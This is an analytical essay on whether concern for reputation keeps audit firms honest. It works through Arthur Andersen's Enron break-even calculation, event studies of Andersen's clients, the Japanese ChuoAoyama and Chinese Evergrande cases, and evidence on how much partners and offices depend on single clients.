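Gilson and Kraakman brought the idea into legal scholarship in *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (1984). They described an investment bank as, in effect, renting its good name to the companies whose shares it sells. In *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, Coffee (2019) gives the usual version now for auditors, which is that a rational firm will not risk a name built over decades for a larger fee from one client.

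### What the argument takes for granted

For the threat of a lost reputation to restrain an auditor, five things have to be true, and each is open to objection.

1. The firm has many clients, so it can afford to lose any one of them. But a partner or a local office may depend heavily on a client that hardly matters to the firm.
2. Failures come to light. But a company with false accounts may recover, or find a buyer, before anyone looks closely.
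3. Blame reaches the audit firm. But the firm can say, sometimes truthfully, that managers deceived it, and outsiders struggle to tell a deceived auditor from a careless or complicit one.
4. Customers punish the firm. But the customers who pay it are companies, and managers who want a lenient auditor may not mind a scandal.
5. The firm decides as one actor and takes a long view. But the partner who signs bears only part of the damage to the firm's name, and, as Fox points out, its leaders may be near retirement with little or no stake in its future income.

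Klein and Leffler acknowledged some of these weaknesses. If buyers cannot tell which seller cheated, the lost sales fall on the whole industry, and each seller has less reason to be honest. If buyers forget the cheating, or if new buyers who never heard about it keep arriving, a seller can gain more by cheating, and only a larger premium will keep the seller honest.

Even official findings of poor work may not reach the people who choose auditors. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) report in *The State of Audit Quality* that the chair of the PCAOB called a 46 per cent deficiency rate in its inspections "unacceptably high", while audit committee members generally believe that audit quality is very high. Both could be right, because a deficiency usually means that the auditor gathered too little evidence for its opinion, and the accounts may still be accurate. But in that case a firm can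 do weak work for years without its clients noticing any harm.

In a doctoral thesis, Erinc and a co-author, Angela Pettinicchio, found that companies tend to prefer auditors with better PCAOB inspection results. Studies of public criticism in Britain disagree about its effects. According to McLennan and Park, Firth (1990) found that auditors criticised in government investigations lost clients and had to charge new ones less, though they kept their fees from existing clients. Lennox found that criticised auditors suffered no fall in demand. McLennan and Park suggest that ordinary criticism may do little harm while an occasional decisive scandal destroys a firm's reputation. If so, a firm has much stronger reasons to avoid such a scandal than to avoid routine bad work.

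### Would it have paid Andersen to go along with Enron?

A firm that cares only about money will acquiesce if

G > p × L

where G is what it gains by keeping the client, p is the probability of exposure and L is what exposure would cost it. McLennan and Park derive the same condition as the smallest bribe that a trusted auditor would accept. If such an auditor earns a fee f each year, and δ is the value today of a dollar due next year, its future fees are worth δf/(1 − δ). Exposure comes only if the client fails, which happens with probability 1 − p_B, where p_B is the chance that a company in bad condition survives. The smallest acceptable bribe is therefore (1 − p_B) × δf/(1 − δ). With a fee of $1 million, δ at 0.9 and a 60 per cent chance that the client fails, the auditor would refuse anything below $5.4 million. In the model an audit costs nothing to perform, so the whole fee is profit.

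Andersen had worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion and hoped that Enron would eventually pay it $100 million a year. This calculation assumes that Andersen kept 20 per cent of its revenue as profit and discounted future money at 10 per cent a year. If refusing to approve Enron's accounts would have cost it ten years of the hoped-for fees, keeping Enron was worth $20 million a year in profit, or about $123 million in present value. If Andersen would otherwise have continued for ever at the same size, and exposure would have destroyed it, it stood to lose $1.86 billion a year, or $18.6 billion in present value. Dividing $123 million by $18.6 billion gives a break-even probability of about 0.7 per cent, so Andersen should have refused if it thought the chance of exposure was any higher.

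Only the revenue and the hoped-for fee come from Andersen's actual business. The profit margin doesn't affect the result as long as it is the same for Enron as for other clients, because it cancels out. The other assumptions do affect it, some far more than others.

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even probability of exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Enron's fees continue for ever | 1.1% |
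| Exposure comes after five years | 1.1% |
| Work for Enron is twice as profitable as other work | 1.3% |
| Exposure costs the firm a tenth of its business | 6.6% |
| The last three changes together | 21% |

Mistakes about Enron's fees therefore change the result little, but it depends heavily on how severely customers would punish the firm. Even the complete collapse of a firm may cost its people less than $18.6 billion, since many of Andersen's employees found jobs at the other large firms. Researchers have used share prices to test a separate question, how the collapse affected the reputation of Andersen's other clients.

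### Judge Easterbrook's argument

In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), a federal appeals court relied partly on this reasoning to reject a lawsuit by investors in the bank Continental Illinois, who accused its auditor of taking part in a fraud over bad loans. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that "an accountant's greatest asset is his reputation for honesty", and that it would be irrational for accountants to join a client's fraud because the audit fees were far too small to justify the risk. The court would not let the case go ahead without a more specific reason to think that the auditor had done something so unprofitable.

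Coffee replies that such "irrationality" appears increasingly common. He points to 2018, when scandals involved all four of the largest audit firms. A court ordered PwC to pay $625.3 million for failing to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank in Alabama. In Britain, after the construction company Carillion collapsed, a House of Commons report called the four firms a "cozy club".

These examples count against presuming that a large firm's interests will keep it honest. Fox argues that if the expected loss always exceeded the extra fees, and firms always acted to maximise their own value, gatekeepers would never knowingly or carelessly approve a false statement. Since they do, at least one of those assumptions must sometimes be wrong. The examples don't show that any firm decided a fraud was worth approving, because an auditor can miss a fraud without taking part in it. Nor does anyone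 know how many false accounts auditors refused to sign to protect their reputations.

Easterbrook's presumption also weakens the incentive it relies on. Lawsuits are one way audit failures come to light, so a court that dismisses them because fraud would be irrational makes exposure less likely, which makes it slightly less irrational for an auditor to acquiesce in a client's fraud.

### When investors stop worrying

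A company gains from hiring a trusted auditor only while investors worry that its accounts might be wrong. In his bubble hypothesis, Coffee argued that investors stop worrying during a long boom. The law still requires an audit, but the company no longer needs an auditor with an especially good name to attract buyers for its shares. The auditor's reputation then earns it less, so the auditor has less reason to protect it.

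He also suggested that investors in the late 1990s might have actively wanted gatekeepers to approve exaggerated statements. Fox finds this hard to believe of auditors. People selling shares would be happy with an inflated price, but buyers would not, unless they expected to sell to someone even more optimistic. Fox thinks most buyers in a bubble sincerely believe in the companies' growth and have no plan to get out before it bursts. This is a stronger objection to the idea that investors want exaggeration than to the idea that they are indifferent, since such buyers may see little reason to ask who audited a company.

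Indifference to reputation would have to last a long time to change the Andersen calculation much. If reputation earned the firm nothing for three years and then recovered completely, the $18.6 billion at stake would fall by about a quarter, and the break-even probability would rise only from 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. A boom may matter more because it lowers the chance of exposure. In McLennan and Park's model, an investigation follows only when a client fails, and in a boom even a weak company can often raise enough new money to survive. An auditor may therefore believe that nobody will investigate, and be right for several years.

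Fox prefers a different explanation for the 1990s. He argues that investors valued reliable information, and so an auditor's good name, as much as ever, but companies increasingly paid managers in shares and options. On his account, managers therefore had more to gain from inflated profits and would pay more for an auditor who accepted them.

### When a good name is a reason to keep quiet

Concern for reputation may restrain an auditor or be too weak to do so. In *The Auditor's Slippery Slope* (2010), Corona and Randhawa model a third case, in which it does harm because an auditor conceals an early mistake to protect its name.

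Suppose an auditor approves a company's accounts without noticing $5 million of invented sales. The next year it finds $10 million of them and realises they began the year before. If it reports the fraud, it also reveals that its last opinion was wrong. The admission would certainly cost it $50 million in lost business, while silence carries a one-in-ten chance of a scandal costing $300 million. The expected cost of silence is $30 million, so the auditor keeps quiet. By the third year the invented sales may have reached $20 million, and the auditor has a deliberate lie to hide as well as a mistake.

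DeAngelo's bond does not solve this problem. A larger firm with a better name has more to lose from a scandal, but also more to lose from admitting a mistake. If both losses double, to $100 million and $600 million, silence is still cheaper. The bond deters an auditor from starting to cheat, but it can also deter an auditor that has made a mistake from admitting it.

Firms face a similar difficulty when they police their own partners. Fox notes that a firm is reluctant to conclude that a partner wrongly approved a client's accounts, because the partner acted for the firm and the finding could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. He suggests that firms can look more freely for careless work that happened to do no harm. Rotating the partner in charge also helps, because the new partner does not want to be blamed later for a predecessor's errors.

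A firm can also protect its name by interfering with how outsiders measure its work. Coffee recounts that in 2018 US prosecutors charged several KPMG executives over an alleged scheme to learn in advance which of the firm's audits the PCAOB would inspect. A firm with that information could improve those audits and leave the rest unchanged.

### Four firms with similar records

A large company unhappy with its auditor has about four firms to choose from, and it gains little by switching if all four have had comparable scandals. Each firm's reputation then only has to be no worse than those of the other three. Coffee argued that a scandal could severely damage one firm among a dozen, but that in a concentrated industry every firm may have had similar embarrassments. More recently, Coffee has suggested that the four firms may treat reputation as a "wasting asset", something to use up gradually.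 They have less need to show that they are better than their rivals at detecting fraud, and more reason to accommodate managers while avoiding any scandal large enough to ruin the firm.

Fox doubts that concentration makes a bad firm harder to identify. Suppose there are 1,200 audits a year and a normal firm fails on one in a hundred. If twelve firms share the work equally, a normal firm has about one failure a year and a firm three times as bad has about three, a difference that could easily be luck. If four firms share it, the figures are about three and nine, which is harder to attribute to luck. Andersen had a worse record than its rivals, and Fox thinks people would have taken longer to notice if three smaller firms had shared its failures.

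But knowing which firm is worst does not make it easy for a client to leave. Fox himself points out that a new auditor has to spend time and money learning about the company, and that investors may suspect the company of switching because the old auditor objected to its accounts. Firms therefore compete less for a company that already has an auditor than you would expect from the number of firms.

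In McLennan and Park's model, the fee premium eventually shrinks as the group of trusted firms grows. Beyond a certain size, its members earn too little from their reputations to refuse a bribe. Regulators who want clients to be able to leave a bad auditor need more trusted firms, but adding them can reduce the profits that were supposed to keep auditors honest.

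## What Arthur Andersen's collapse shows about auditor reputation

The break-even calculation for Andersen assumed that exposure would destroy the firm, and Andersen did stop auditing public companies less than a year after Enron's first bad results. The collapse came too late to help Enron's shareholders, and it supports the reputational theory only to the extent that clients left because they no longer trusted Andersen. Some may instead have left because they expected the firm to close, since prosecutors had charged it with a crime that could have ended its right to audit.

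### From Waste Management to the Supreme Court

Andersen had been through several scandals before Enron, which Brickey (2003) describes in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*. In 1996 the firm paid $10.3 million to settle federal fraud charges over its work for Colonial Realty, a Connecticut property company. In 2001 it settled a shareholder suit over the appliance maker Sunbeam for $110 million. That June it paid a $7 million fine over its audits of the refuse company Waste Management, which had corrected its past profits by $1.43 billion. The SEC found that Andersen had knowingly or recklessly issued false audit reports, and the settlement permanently barred the firm from breaking the securities laws. By then Andersen had promoted one of the partners whom the SEC suspended over the affair, and he also devised the firm's policy on keeping and destroying client documents.

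| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2001 | Enron reports a quarterly loss of $618 million and says it will cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion |
| 23 October 2001 | Andersen's Enron team starts shredding documents, four days after learning of an SEC inquiry |
| 8 November 2001 | Enron restates its accounts back to 1997, and Andersen receives an SEC subpoena; the order to stop shredding goes out the next day |
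| 2 December 2001 | Enron files for bankruptcy |
| 10 January 2002 | Andersen publicly admits the shredding |
| 14 March 2002 | Prosecutors indict Andersen on one count of obstructing justice |
| 15 June 2002 | A jury convicts the firm |
| End of August 2002 | Andersen closes its public audit practice; fewer than 3,000 of its 28,000 US partners and staff remain |
| 31 May 2005 | The Supreme Court reverses the conviction |

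The Supreme Court reversed the firm's conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because of the judge's instructions to the jury. The law made it a crime to "corruptly persuade" others to destroy documents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005), the Court held that this covers only people who know they are doing wrong, and the lower courts had not required the jury to find that. The Court did not rule that the shredding was innocent, and by then the firm had been out of business for almost three years.

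Andersen was charged with destroying documents, not with approving Enron's accounts. Its competitors could therefore have learned that obstruction can put an audit firm out of business, and learned much less about the consequences of a bad audit.

### Did clients leave a bad name or a condemned firm?

Under SEC rules, a felony conviction would have disqualified Andersen from auditing public companies unless the SEC granted a waiver, and the SEC would not promise one. Andersen's lawyers called an indictment a death sentence before trial. Even clients happy with their own audits had to consider switching firms.

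Barton (2005), in *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?*, studied when Andersen's clients left and where they went. About 95 per cent of the companies in the sample switched auditors only after the indictment. By then they had known about the shredding for two months and about Enron's losses for five.

This seems to show that the charge caused the damage, but the timing of audits makes it hard to be sure. Most American companies end their financial year in December, so in January 2002 Andersen was partway through auditing their 2001 accounts. Even a company that had lost all faith in the firm had good reason to let it finish in March, and the indictment came in the middle of that month. But *An Examination of Auditor Choice using Evidence from Andersen's Demise* notes that some clients dismissed Andersen before hiring a replacement, while many others stayed until the audit practice shut down.

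Barton found that the clients who left Andersen first were the ones most visible to investors. They had more analysts and journalists following them, more institutional shareholders and busier trading in their shares, and they had recently raised more money. Most went to another of the five largest firms. The criminal charge threatened every client, but these companies had the most to lose if investors doubted their accounts, so their early departure fits the reputational theory. But they were also attractive clients who would have had little trouble finding a new auditor. A senior employee at Deloitte & Touche told Time magazine that his firm was "going after Andersen companies dead-on".

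Barton also tested whether companies left Andersen sooner when their investors had more reason to distrust management, as measured by managers' shareholdings and company debt. Neither measure was related to when companies left.

Andersen began losing clients in 2000 and early 2001, before the Enron scandal, according to the accounting scholar Ray Ball. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) cites his account. No indictment was in prospect then, so these losses are better evidence of a damaged reputation than later ones. However, shareholder suits were also reducing the money available to pay future claims, which could have given clients another reason to leave.

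### What share prices can reveal

Companies take months to change auditor, but investors can sell their shares within minutes. If investors trusted Andersen's other clients less after the firm admitted shredding documents, those companies' shares should have fallen at once, well before the indictment.

Researchers test this with an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market. The abnormal return on a given day is then

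AR = R − (α + β × M)

where R is the share's actual return, M is the market's return, and α and β come from the share's behaviour in an earlier period. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2, so the share normally moves 1.2 per cent when the market moves 1 per cent. If the market falls 1 per cent on the day of the news and the share falls 3.2 per cent, the abnormal return is −2 per cent. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a window of a few days, average them across companies, and ask whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain.

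An event study works best when the companies' events fall on different days. In a study of 100 mergers, unrelated news raises some share prices and lowers others, so its effects mostly average out. Andersen's clients all had their event on the same day, so one unrelated piece of news could have moved many of their share prices together.

*Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) examined the share prices of Andersen's other clients over the three days beginning 10 January 2002, when Andersen admitted destroying Enron documents. The clients had significantly negative abnormal returns, and the losses were larger for clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had lowered their opinion of the quality of Andersen's audits. They could not show that clients paying more for non-audit services lost more. *The market reaction to Arthur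 Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* (Nelson, Price and Rountree, 2008) used their average loss of $37.1 million for each of 284 clients to calculate a total of about $10.5 billion.

The size of the fall depends on which market index is used as the benchmark. Doogar, Sougiannis and Xie (2007) point out in *Auditor Credibility Impairment Spillovers* that when Chaney and Philipich measured returns against one broad index, the clients of all the large audit firms seemed to have lost value, but that most had gained against an index that gives every company equal weight. With either index, Andersen's clients usually did worse than its competitors' clients, so the evidence for a loss of reputation rests mainly on that gap.

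Nelson and colleagues explained the gap without reference to reputation. Oil prices fell sharply in the same few days, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from the other large firms' clients. They found that these two facts together accounted for the worse returns of Andersen's clients and the still worse returns in Houston.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the oil news lowers energy companies' share prices by 5 per cent and leaves all others unchanged. If energy companies make up 20 per cent of Andersen's clients and 8 per cent of its competitors', the average fall is 1 per cent for Andersen's clients and 0.4 per cent for its competitors'. If they make up 60 per cent of the Houston office's clients, the average fall there is 3 per cent. Reputational damage that was worst in the office responsible would produce the same pattern,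 but investors in this example reacted only to the oil news.

This is a convincing objection to the January result, especially for Houston, the centre of the American oil industry, but it does not prove that investors were indifferent. A large move in oil prices could mask a modest loss of trust, and investors who had been reading about Enron since October may have sold earlier. Nelson and colleagues also checked two other Enron-related events and found little support for a reputational effect in those either.

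Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006), in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, looked at the days around 14 March instead. Andersen's clients again had negative abnormal returns, and the returns were lower for clients whose fees gave investors reason to doubt Andersen's independence. When a company dismissed Andersen quickly, its shares did better if it named one of the four remaining large firms as the replacement than if it named a smaller firm or none.

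Part of the fall in March could reflect the expected cost and disruption of changing auditor. Investors may also have cared about losing someone to sue, since a rich audit firm is a kind of insurance policy for shareholders and a firm about to collapse can't pay claims. The link with fees is harder to explain this way, and it is the study's best evidence that investors were worried about the audits themselves. But Chaney and Philipich found no link with non-audit fees in January.

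Doogar and colleagues studied 25 pieces of bad news about Andersen's audits of Waste Management, Sunbeam and Enron. For 12 of them, the average abnormal return was significantly negative both for Andersen's clients and for other auditors' clients. Share prices fell most at companies with weak cash flow or doubtful accounting. Eight of the 12 came before October 2001. The strongest reaction was in June 2001, when the SEC penalised Andersen over Waste Management.

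These results are tentative because the study picked out periods in which share prices had fallen and then looked for signs of distrust within them. A general fall in the shares of weak companies could produce the same pattern. If the interpretation is right, Andersen's competitors shared the damage, which is a difficulty for the theory. Klein and Leffler had already recognized that a seller has less reason to be honest when its cheating hurts the whole industry's sales.

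An auditor suffers only when clients leave, pay less or new ones stop coming, not when a client's share price falls. The record of departures therefore matters more than any of these returns.

### Was Andersen worse than its competitors?

If Andersen had been much worse than the other large audit firms, its collapse would at least have punished the right firm. One way to check whether it was worse is to compare how often each firm's clients restated their accounts, meaning they published corrections to past figures.

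Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, examined restatements at about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 to 2001. After controlling for client size, region, industry and year, they found no evidence that Andersen's record differed significantly from that of the other large firms. Fox's argument that concentration made Andersen easier to identify as the worst firm depends on Andersen having a worse record, which they did not find in the restatements.

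Restatements are an imperfect measure of audit quality because someone has to find the error first. A lenient auditor that never makes its clients correct errors could have an excellent record until one of them goes bankrupt. Cahan, Zhang and Veenman (2011), in *Did the waste management audit failures signal lower firm-wide audit quality*, therefore used other signs of poor auditing: unusual accounting adjustments, profits that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, and SEC enforcement cases. They found no overall evidence that Andersen's audits of large and medium-sized companies were worse between 1992 and 2001.

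They did find that from August 2000, when Andersen separated from its consulting arm, until the end of 2001, Andersen's clients with a high risk of being sued used more aggressive accounting than comparable clients of other large firms. *Did Houston clients of Arthur Andersen recognize publicly available bad news* adds that the Houston office's clients were slower to reflect bad news in their profits than the Houston clients of other large auditors. So Andersen may have been lax where laxity was most dangerous, even though its average audit was as good as anyone's. Brickey reports that management at Enron could overrule Andersen's technical experts and had one of them, Carl Bass, removed from the Enron account because it disliked his advice.

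Later evidence also counts against the idea that Andersen was full of bad auditors. *BYU Study* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2022) describes a comparison of 199 former Andersen employees who had become partners at the four remaining large firms with 1,446 other partners there. Of the former Andersen auditors' clients, 0.8 per cent later restated their accounts, against 2.3 per cent of the others' clients. The former Andersen auditors' clients were also less likely to report suspiciously small profits (12 per cent against 14.8 per cent) and paid 4.4 per cent higher fees, which may reflect more hours of work.

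Tim Seidel, one of the researchers, thinks that the former Andersen auditors remember how badly things can go and want to undo the stigma. That would make reputation a strong motive for people who have already lost theirs. But these auditors stayed in the profession, and competitors made them partners despite knowing where they came from, so they may have been better than average before the collapse.

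### Germany, Japan and China

In the United States, a scandal hurts an auditor's reputation and its ability to pay damages at the same time. Researchers can separate these two effects more easily in countries where investors rarely recover anything from auditors.

German law protected auditors from large claims when an accounting scandal broke at ComROAD, a recently listed client of KPMG. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found abnormal returns of −3 per cent for KPMG's clients around the news, with larger falls at companies whose investors probably needed a good audit most. More clients than usual also parted from KPMG in 2002, the year of the scandal. Most were small and newly listed, like ComROAD, and Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have been dropping risky clients. The share prices therefore support the theory better than the departures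 do.

Lawsuits against auditors were almost unknown in Japan. ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate and one of the country's largest audit firms, audited the cosmetics company Kanebo. In April 2005 Kanebo revealed that it had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Prosecutors searched the audit firm's offices that summer, and the following March its former auditors pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. On 10 May 2006 the regulator suspended the firm for two months, starting in July. PwC then split the firm in two. It renamed most of it Misuzu and moved clients such as Sony and Toyota to a smaller firm, Aarata, which was supposed to have higher standards.

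Skinner and Srinivasan counted 469 listed clients at ChuoAoyama in the financial year before the suspension. A year later the firm and its two successors had 362, a loss of 23 per cent. Other large Japanese firms usually lost about 1 per cent of their clients in a year. Larger and faster-growing companies were more likely to leave. Partners in Japan sign audit reports by name, and no client that moved to an unrelated firm in 2006 kept a partner who had signed its previous report, so the clients were not just following a favourite auditor.

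The timing also makes it unlikely that these clients expected the firm to close. The regulator had scheduled the suspension for after the annual reporting season, the accountants' professional body discouraged competitors from poaching, and departures stopped once the suspension ended. Another scandal, at the financial group Nikko Cordial, did not come to light until December 2006, and PwC announced the following February that Misuzu would close.

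This is the best evidence that an auditor can lose clients through damage to its reputation alone, but most clients stayed. Skinner and Srinivasan could date the choices of 453 clients. Of these, 199 hired a temporary auditor and then came back, and 99 came back after two months with no auditor. The Andersen calculation also assumed a total loss. If Andersen had lost only 23 per cent of its business when exposed, as in this case, the break-even probability would have been about 2.9 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent.

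ChuoAoyama's clients were slow to react. The firm had 471 clients in the year before the searches and 469 in the year of the searches, so the arrests and indictments had almost no effect on client numbers. Many left only after the regulator suspended the firm. The suspension also made leaving easier, because a company that had to find a temporary auditor had already done much of the work of switching.

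Investors' reactions were weaker still. Skinner and Srinivasan found an average abnormal return of −0.15 per cent a day across three-day windows around 11 events, at the edge of statistical significance. They regard this as small, though over all 33 days it would add up to about 5 per cent. Numata and Takeda's *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan* (2010) found that announcements of ChuoAoyama's poor audits significantly reduced the share prices of its clients and, to a lesser extent, those of clients of other large audit firms. The news came out gradually over two years, so neither study could determine exactly when investors learned what.

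PwC clearly thought its name was worth protecting. Its chief executive, Samuel DiPiazza, later said the firm had given up a lot of business in Japan for the sake of quality. But Chuo, the larger of the two firms that merged to form ChuoAoyama in 2000, had been involved in three earlier accounting scandals, and PwC intervened only once Kanebo had become a national scandal.

PwC has since faced a similar problem in China. The property developer Evergrande inflated its revenue by about $78 billion over 2019 and 2020 while PwC's mainland firm was its auditor. In September 2024 Chinese regulators fined the firm 441 million yuan and suspended it for six months. Dozens of Chinese companies, many of them state-owned, had dropped PwC or abandoned plans to hire it before regulators announced the penalty. These clients acted faster than those in Japan, but that may not show that they cared about reputation.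 Rules issued in 2023 had told state-owned and listed companies to be extremely cautious about auditors with recent penalties, so a client that expected PwC to be punished had a reason to leave whatever it thought of the audits.

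## Fee dependence of firms, offices and partners

A partner in a local office runs the audit, deals with the client's managers and decides whether the firm will sign, although the reputational argument treats the audit firm as a single decision-maker with thousands of clients. Fee dependence is the share of income that would disappear if one client left, and it varies greatly depending on whether you measure the income of the firm, the office or the partner.

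### The same client at three levels

Suppose a company pays $6 million a year for its audit. That is about 0.07 per cent of revenue for an audit firm that takes in $9 billion, and head office would barely notice the loss. For a local office that bills $60 million, it is 10 per cent, enough that some of the staff would lose their jobs if the client left. The partner in charge may be responsible for only $10 million of fees, so the same client makes up 60 per cent of that partner's practice.

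Coffee argued that the lead partner on a large audit has virtually a one-client practice. The $100 million a year that Andersen hoped to earn from Enron was about 1 per cent of the firm's revenue, but if Coffee is right, Enron would have provided nearly all of the lead partner's fees.

Regulators had noticed the difference before Enron. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) cites a 1996 warning from SEC commissioner Steven Wallman about offices or partners that earn a material percentage of their revenue from one client. It also cites an Australian auditing standard that suggested limiting any one client to about 15 per cent of an office's fees. The office in the example above would be well within that limit, even though the partner depended on the client for most of his work.

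In some small firms, the firm, the office and the partner all depend on one client. MSCI's *Are Audit Firms Spread Too Thin?* found that, of more than 900 audit firms worldwide, 36.3 per cent relied on a single public company for all their auditing revenue. Another 9.5 per cent relied on one for at least half. These figures probably leave out private clients, whose audit fees are harder to find, so they may overstate the dependence. But DeAngelo's argument that other clients keep an auditor honest hardly applies to a firm with few or no other clients.

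### The partner's calculation

Suppose the partner's pay is proportional to the fees he is responsible for, and the client will certainly leave if he refuses to approve its accounts. Refusing then costs him 60 per cent of his income. If he acquiesces, he loses nothing unless the false accounts come to light, in which case he loses all of it. With income Y and a probability of exposure p, he gains by acquiescing if

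0.6 × Y > p × Y

The partner's break-even probability of exposure is therefore 60 per cent, compared with about 0.7 per cent for Andersen as a firm. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the firm should want its partner to refuse, but the partner is better off signing.

The 60 per cent figure is only as reliable as its assumptions. The table shows the effect of changing each one separately for a partner who is ten years from retirement and discounts future income at 10 per cent a year.

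| Change to the assumptions | Break-even probability of exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| The client has only an even chance of leaving after a refusal | 30% |
| Exposure also brings personal penalties equal to the lost income | 30% |
| The partner replaces the lost client after two years | 17% |
| Exposure comes after five years | Above 100% |

The last figure means that the partner gains by giving in even if exposure is certain. Refusing costs him 60 per cent of his income for ten years, worth about 3.7 years' pay today. Exposure after five years costs him his income for the remaining five, worth about 2.4 years' pay today. None of the other changes brings his break-even probability close to the firm's.

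The calculation leaves out conscience, the risk of prison and concern for colleagues. Fox thinks professional pride and loyalty to the firm used to restrain partners, but both have weakened. Partners in a small firm knew one another, and those who expected to spend their whole career there took harm to the firm personally. That feeling is weaker in a firm with thousands of partners, many of whom expect to move, and each partner also has a smaller financial stake in the firm's name.

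Offices have a milder version of the same problem. As Reynolds and Francis explain, a local office benefits most from the fees it brings in, while the whole firm shares the damage from a lawsuit or scandal. The office still suffers some of that damage. Reynolds and Francis cite a 1990 study by Wilson and Grimlund, which found that when the SEC judged an audit deficient, the office responsible had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than the firm's other offices did.

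### Do auditors go easier on important clients?

If fee dependence makes auditors lenient, a client that is large relative to its auditor's office should get more lenient treatment. Reynolds and Francis tested this with the 1996 accounts of 6,747 US companies that used the largest audit firms. They identified the responsible office from the letterhead of each audit report, which gave them 499 offices with 1 to 139 public clients each.

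There was a serious argument that auditors might instead be stricter with important clients, to protect their own reputations. A large client can pay more, but its collapse attracts more attention and bigger lawsuits. Reynolds and Francis point out that a claim for a 10 per cent fall in the value of General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the large audit firms.

Reynolds and Francis first looked at going-concern reports, in which the auditor warns of substantial doubt that a company will survive the coming year. Managers dislike these reports, and companies that receive one are more likely to change auditor. The sample covered 2,439 companies that had made a loss or spent more cash on their operations than they took in, and auditors gave 224 of them (9.2 per cent) a going-concern report. Clients that were more important to the office were more likely to receive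 one, after allowing for each company's risk of bankruptcy, past losses, debt, size, previous warnings and later success in raising money.

The effect was small and only just detectable. If a client's importance made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 6 times in 100. Taking the estimate at face value, a client whose share of the office's business was ten percentage points higher would have about a 10.2 per cent chance of a warning instead of 9.2 per cent.

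The second test used accruals, the gap between a company's reported profit and the cash its operations brought in. Many accruals are legitimate, such as a sale for which the customer has not yet paid, but they depend on managers' estimates, which can be used to manipulate profits. Reynolds and Francis predicted each company's normal accruals from its industry, its change in revenue and its plant and equipment, and treated the rest as discretionary. Discretionary accruals averaged 8.7 per cent of assets across 4,952 companies, ignoring whether they raised or lowered profit. They were about 0.4 points smaller for a client whose share was ten points higher. This result was statistically much stronger than the first, and it held for both large and small companies.

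Neither test therefore supports the fee-dependence prediction. Francis sent the paper to the SEC, which was then proposing to restrict consulting for audit clients, and told it that he had found no evidence that reliance on large clients made auditors lenient. (He held a professorship that carried KPMG's name.)

That conclusion is less secure because of how the paper measures a client's importance. The data did not include audit fees, so Reynolds and Francis instead took the logarithm of each client's sales and divided it by the sum of the logarithms for all the office's public clients. On this measure, clients averaged about 8 per cent of their office's audited sales. But logarithms shrink large differences. Suppose an office has ten public clients, one with sales of $10 billion and nine with sales of $100 million each. If the largest pays ten times as much for its audit as each of the others,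 it provides 53 per cent of the office's fees from public clients but scores only 13 per cent, less than the 14 per cent scored by each client in an office with seven equal ones.

The measure therefore mostly reflects how many public clients an office has, and may be a poor guide to whether one client dominates the office. Reynolds and Francis repeated the going-concern test without the smallest and largest offices and got similar results, but this doesn't solve the problem. They also acknowledge that the data omit private clients, which makes the public clients of small offices look more important than they are.

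Failing companies are also a poor sample for detecting the influence of future fees, because they may not survive to pay them. An auditor has far more to gain by indulging a client that looks healthy and is growing fast, as Enron did. The accruals test includes healthy companies, but a few disastrous audits could easily go unnoticed in an average over thousands of companies.

### Later studies of individual partners

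Australian researchers have since used actual fees to measure dependence at the level of the partner. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Does client 'importance' affect audit partner independence?*, they studied the partners who sign the audits of companies listed on the Australian stock exchange. Hossain, Coulton and Wang (2023), in *Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner*, found that the larger a client's share of its partner's total audit fees, the more likely it was to receive a going-concern report and the smaller its discretionary accruals. This agrees with Reynolds and Francis without relying on their logarithms.

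*Do Audit Partners Succumb to Pressure from Important Clients?* (2017), an earlier working paper on which Hossain also worked, reached the same conclusion and found that a client's importance to the partner mattered more than its importance to the office. It also found that profits were just as likely to last into the next year at important clients as at others. If partners had let important clients inflate their profits, those profits would probably have faded sooner. The two papers overlap too much to count as independent confirmation.

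Fear of publicity may not be the whole explanation. Among 18,638 private companies in Belgium between 2008 and 2010, there was no sign that auditors issued going-concern reports less often to clients who were more important to the firm or the partner. Scandals at private companies usually attract less attention, so these auditors should have been less concerned about their reputations.

More warnings do not necessarily mean better audits. *The Effect of Audit Report Failures on Audit Partner Reputation* (Chang, Choy and Duh, 2020) distinguishes two errors: warning about a company that doesn't go bankrupt in the next year, and failing to warn about one that does. A partner who fears being sued over an important client may make the first error more often. Firms may also assign their best partners to their biggest clients, in which case strict treatment of those clients is weak evidence of how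 a partner responds to pressure.

### When dependence does seem to bias auditors

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from auditors who had just lost other business. Organisations that receive more than a certain amount of US federal money must have their use of it audited. When the government raised the threshold from $500,000 to $750,000, some clients no longer needed an audit. The auditors who lost those clients then gave more favourable audits to their remaining ones. Because the loss came from a rule change rather than from anything the auditors had done, the leniency is easier to attribute to their need for work. The result also suggests that leniency depends on how easily an auditor can replace a client, as in the partner's calculation, where replacing the client after two years cut the break-even probability from 60 to 17 per cent.

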